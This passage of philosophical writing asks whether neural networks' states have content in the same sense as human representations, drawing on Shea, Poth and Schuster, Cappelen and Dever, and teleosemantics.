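Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified. This is a reason to consider the whole system as well as its components. Suppose the planning model has recorded the 9:15 train as full, the booking model still treats it as available, and nothing in the system detects the conflict. Each component may represent the train, but we would have little reason to say that the system as a whole takes it to be full.

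Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers have a different concept of representation from cognitive scientists and philosophers of science. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of the paper in *Intro to the Symposium*, the concepts differ on semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. Landau and Keren see more overlap, since in both engineering and philosophy a representation stands for something or carries information about it. They think researchers may move from the engineering notion to the philosophical one if they explain what determines a representation's content.

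Poth and Schuster's conclusion is about what researchers mean by "representation". Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that networks' states get their content in a special way, just as we can't learn about jobs from how physicists use the word "work". But if it is right, we can't treat every state that engineers call a representation as an example that a theory of content has to explain.

### A general theory with different inputs

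One could reply to all these proposals that we need only one general theory, which gives different results for people and machines because the facts about them differ. Eklund's distinction between general and specific theories suggests this reply, and Cappelen and Dever discuss a version of it. For example, names may get their contents from their causal histories, while connectives like "and" get theirs from their role in inference. A single theory can cover both by having a clause for each. We could then add a clause for networks.

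Cappelen and Dever answer that the disagreement may be mostly about terminology. They point out that one could write a single theory of everything in this way, and that what matters is whether it hides useful generalisations. This is a good answer to a theory that merely lists cases, because a rule that gives one explanation for people and an unrelated one for networks is two theories. A theory that is general in a more interesting sense has to explain why such different facts can play the same role. Teleosemantics tries to do this by treating evolution, learning and training as forms of selection, each of which can set a standard for error.

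A general theory of that sort could handle the lifespan factor, since it needs no new clause for an odd predicate. It could probably also handle sentences with unfamiliar parts, as it handles the frog's signal. The hardest case would be a machine whose outputs were neither true nor false, nor open to any comparable kind of error. Applying the theory to different inputs wouldn't be enough for such a machine, because the theory would have to assign a different kind of content. It would then be hard to explain why this was content at all.
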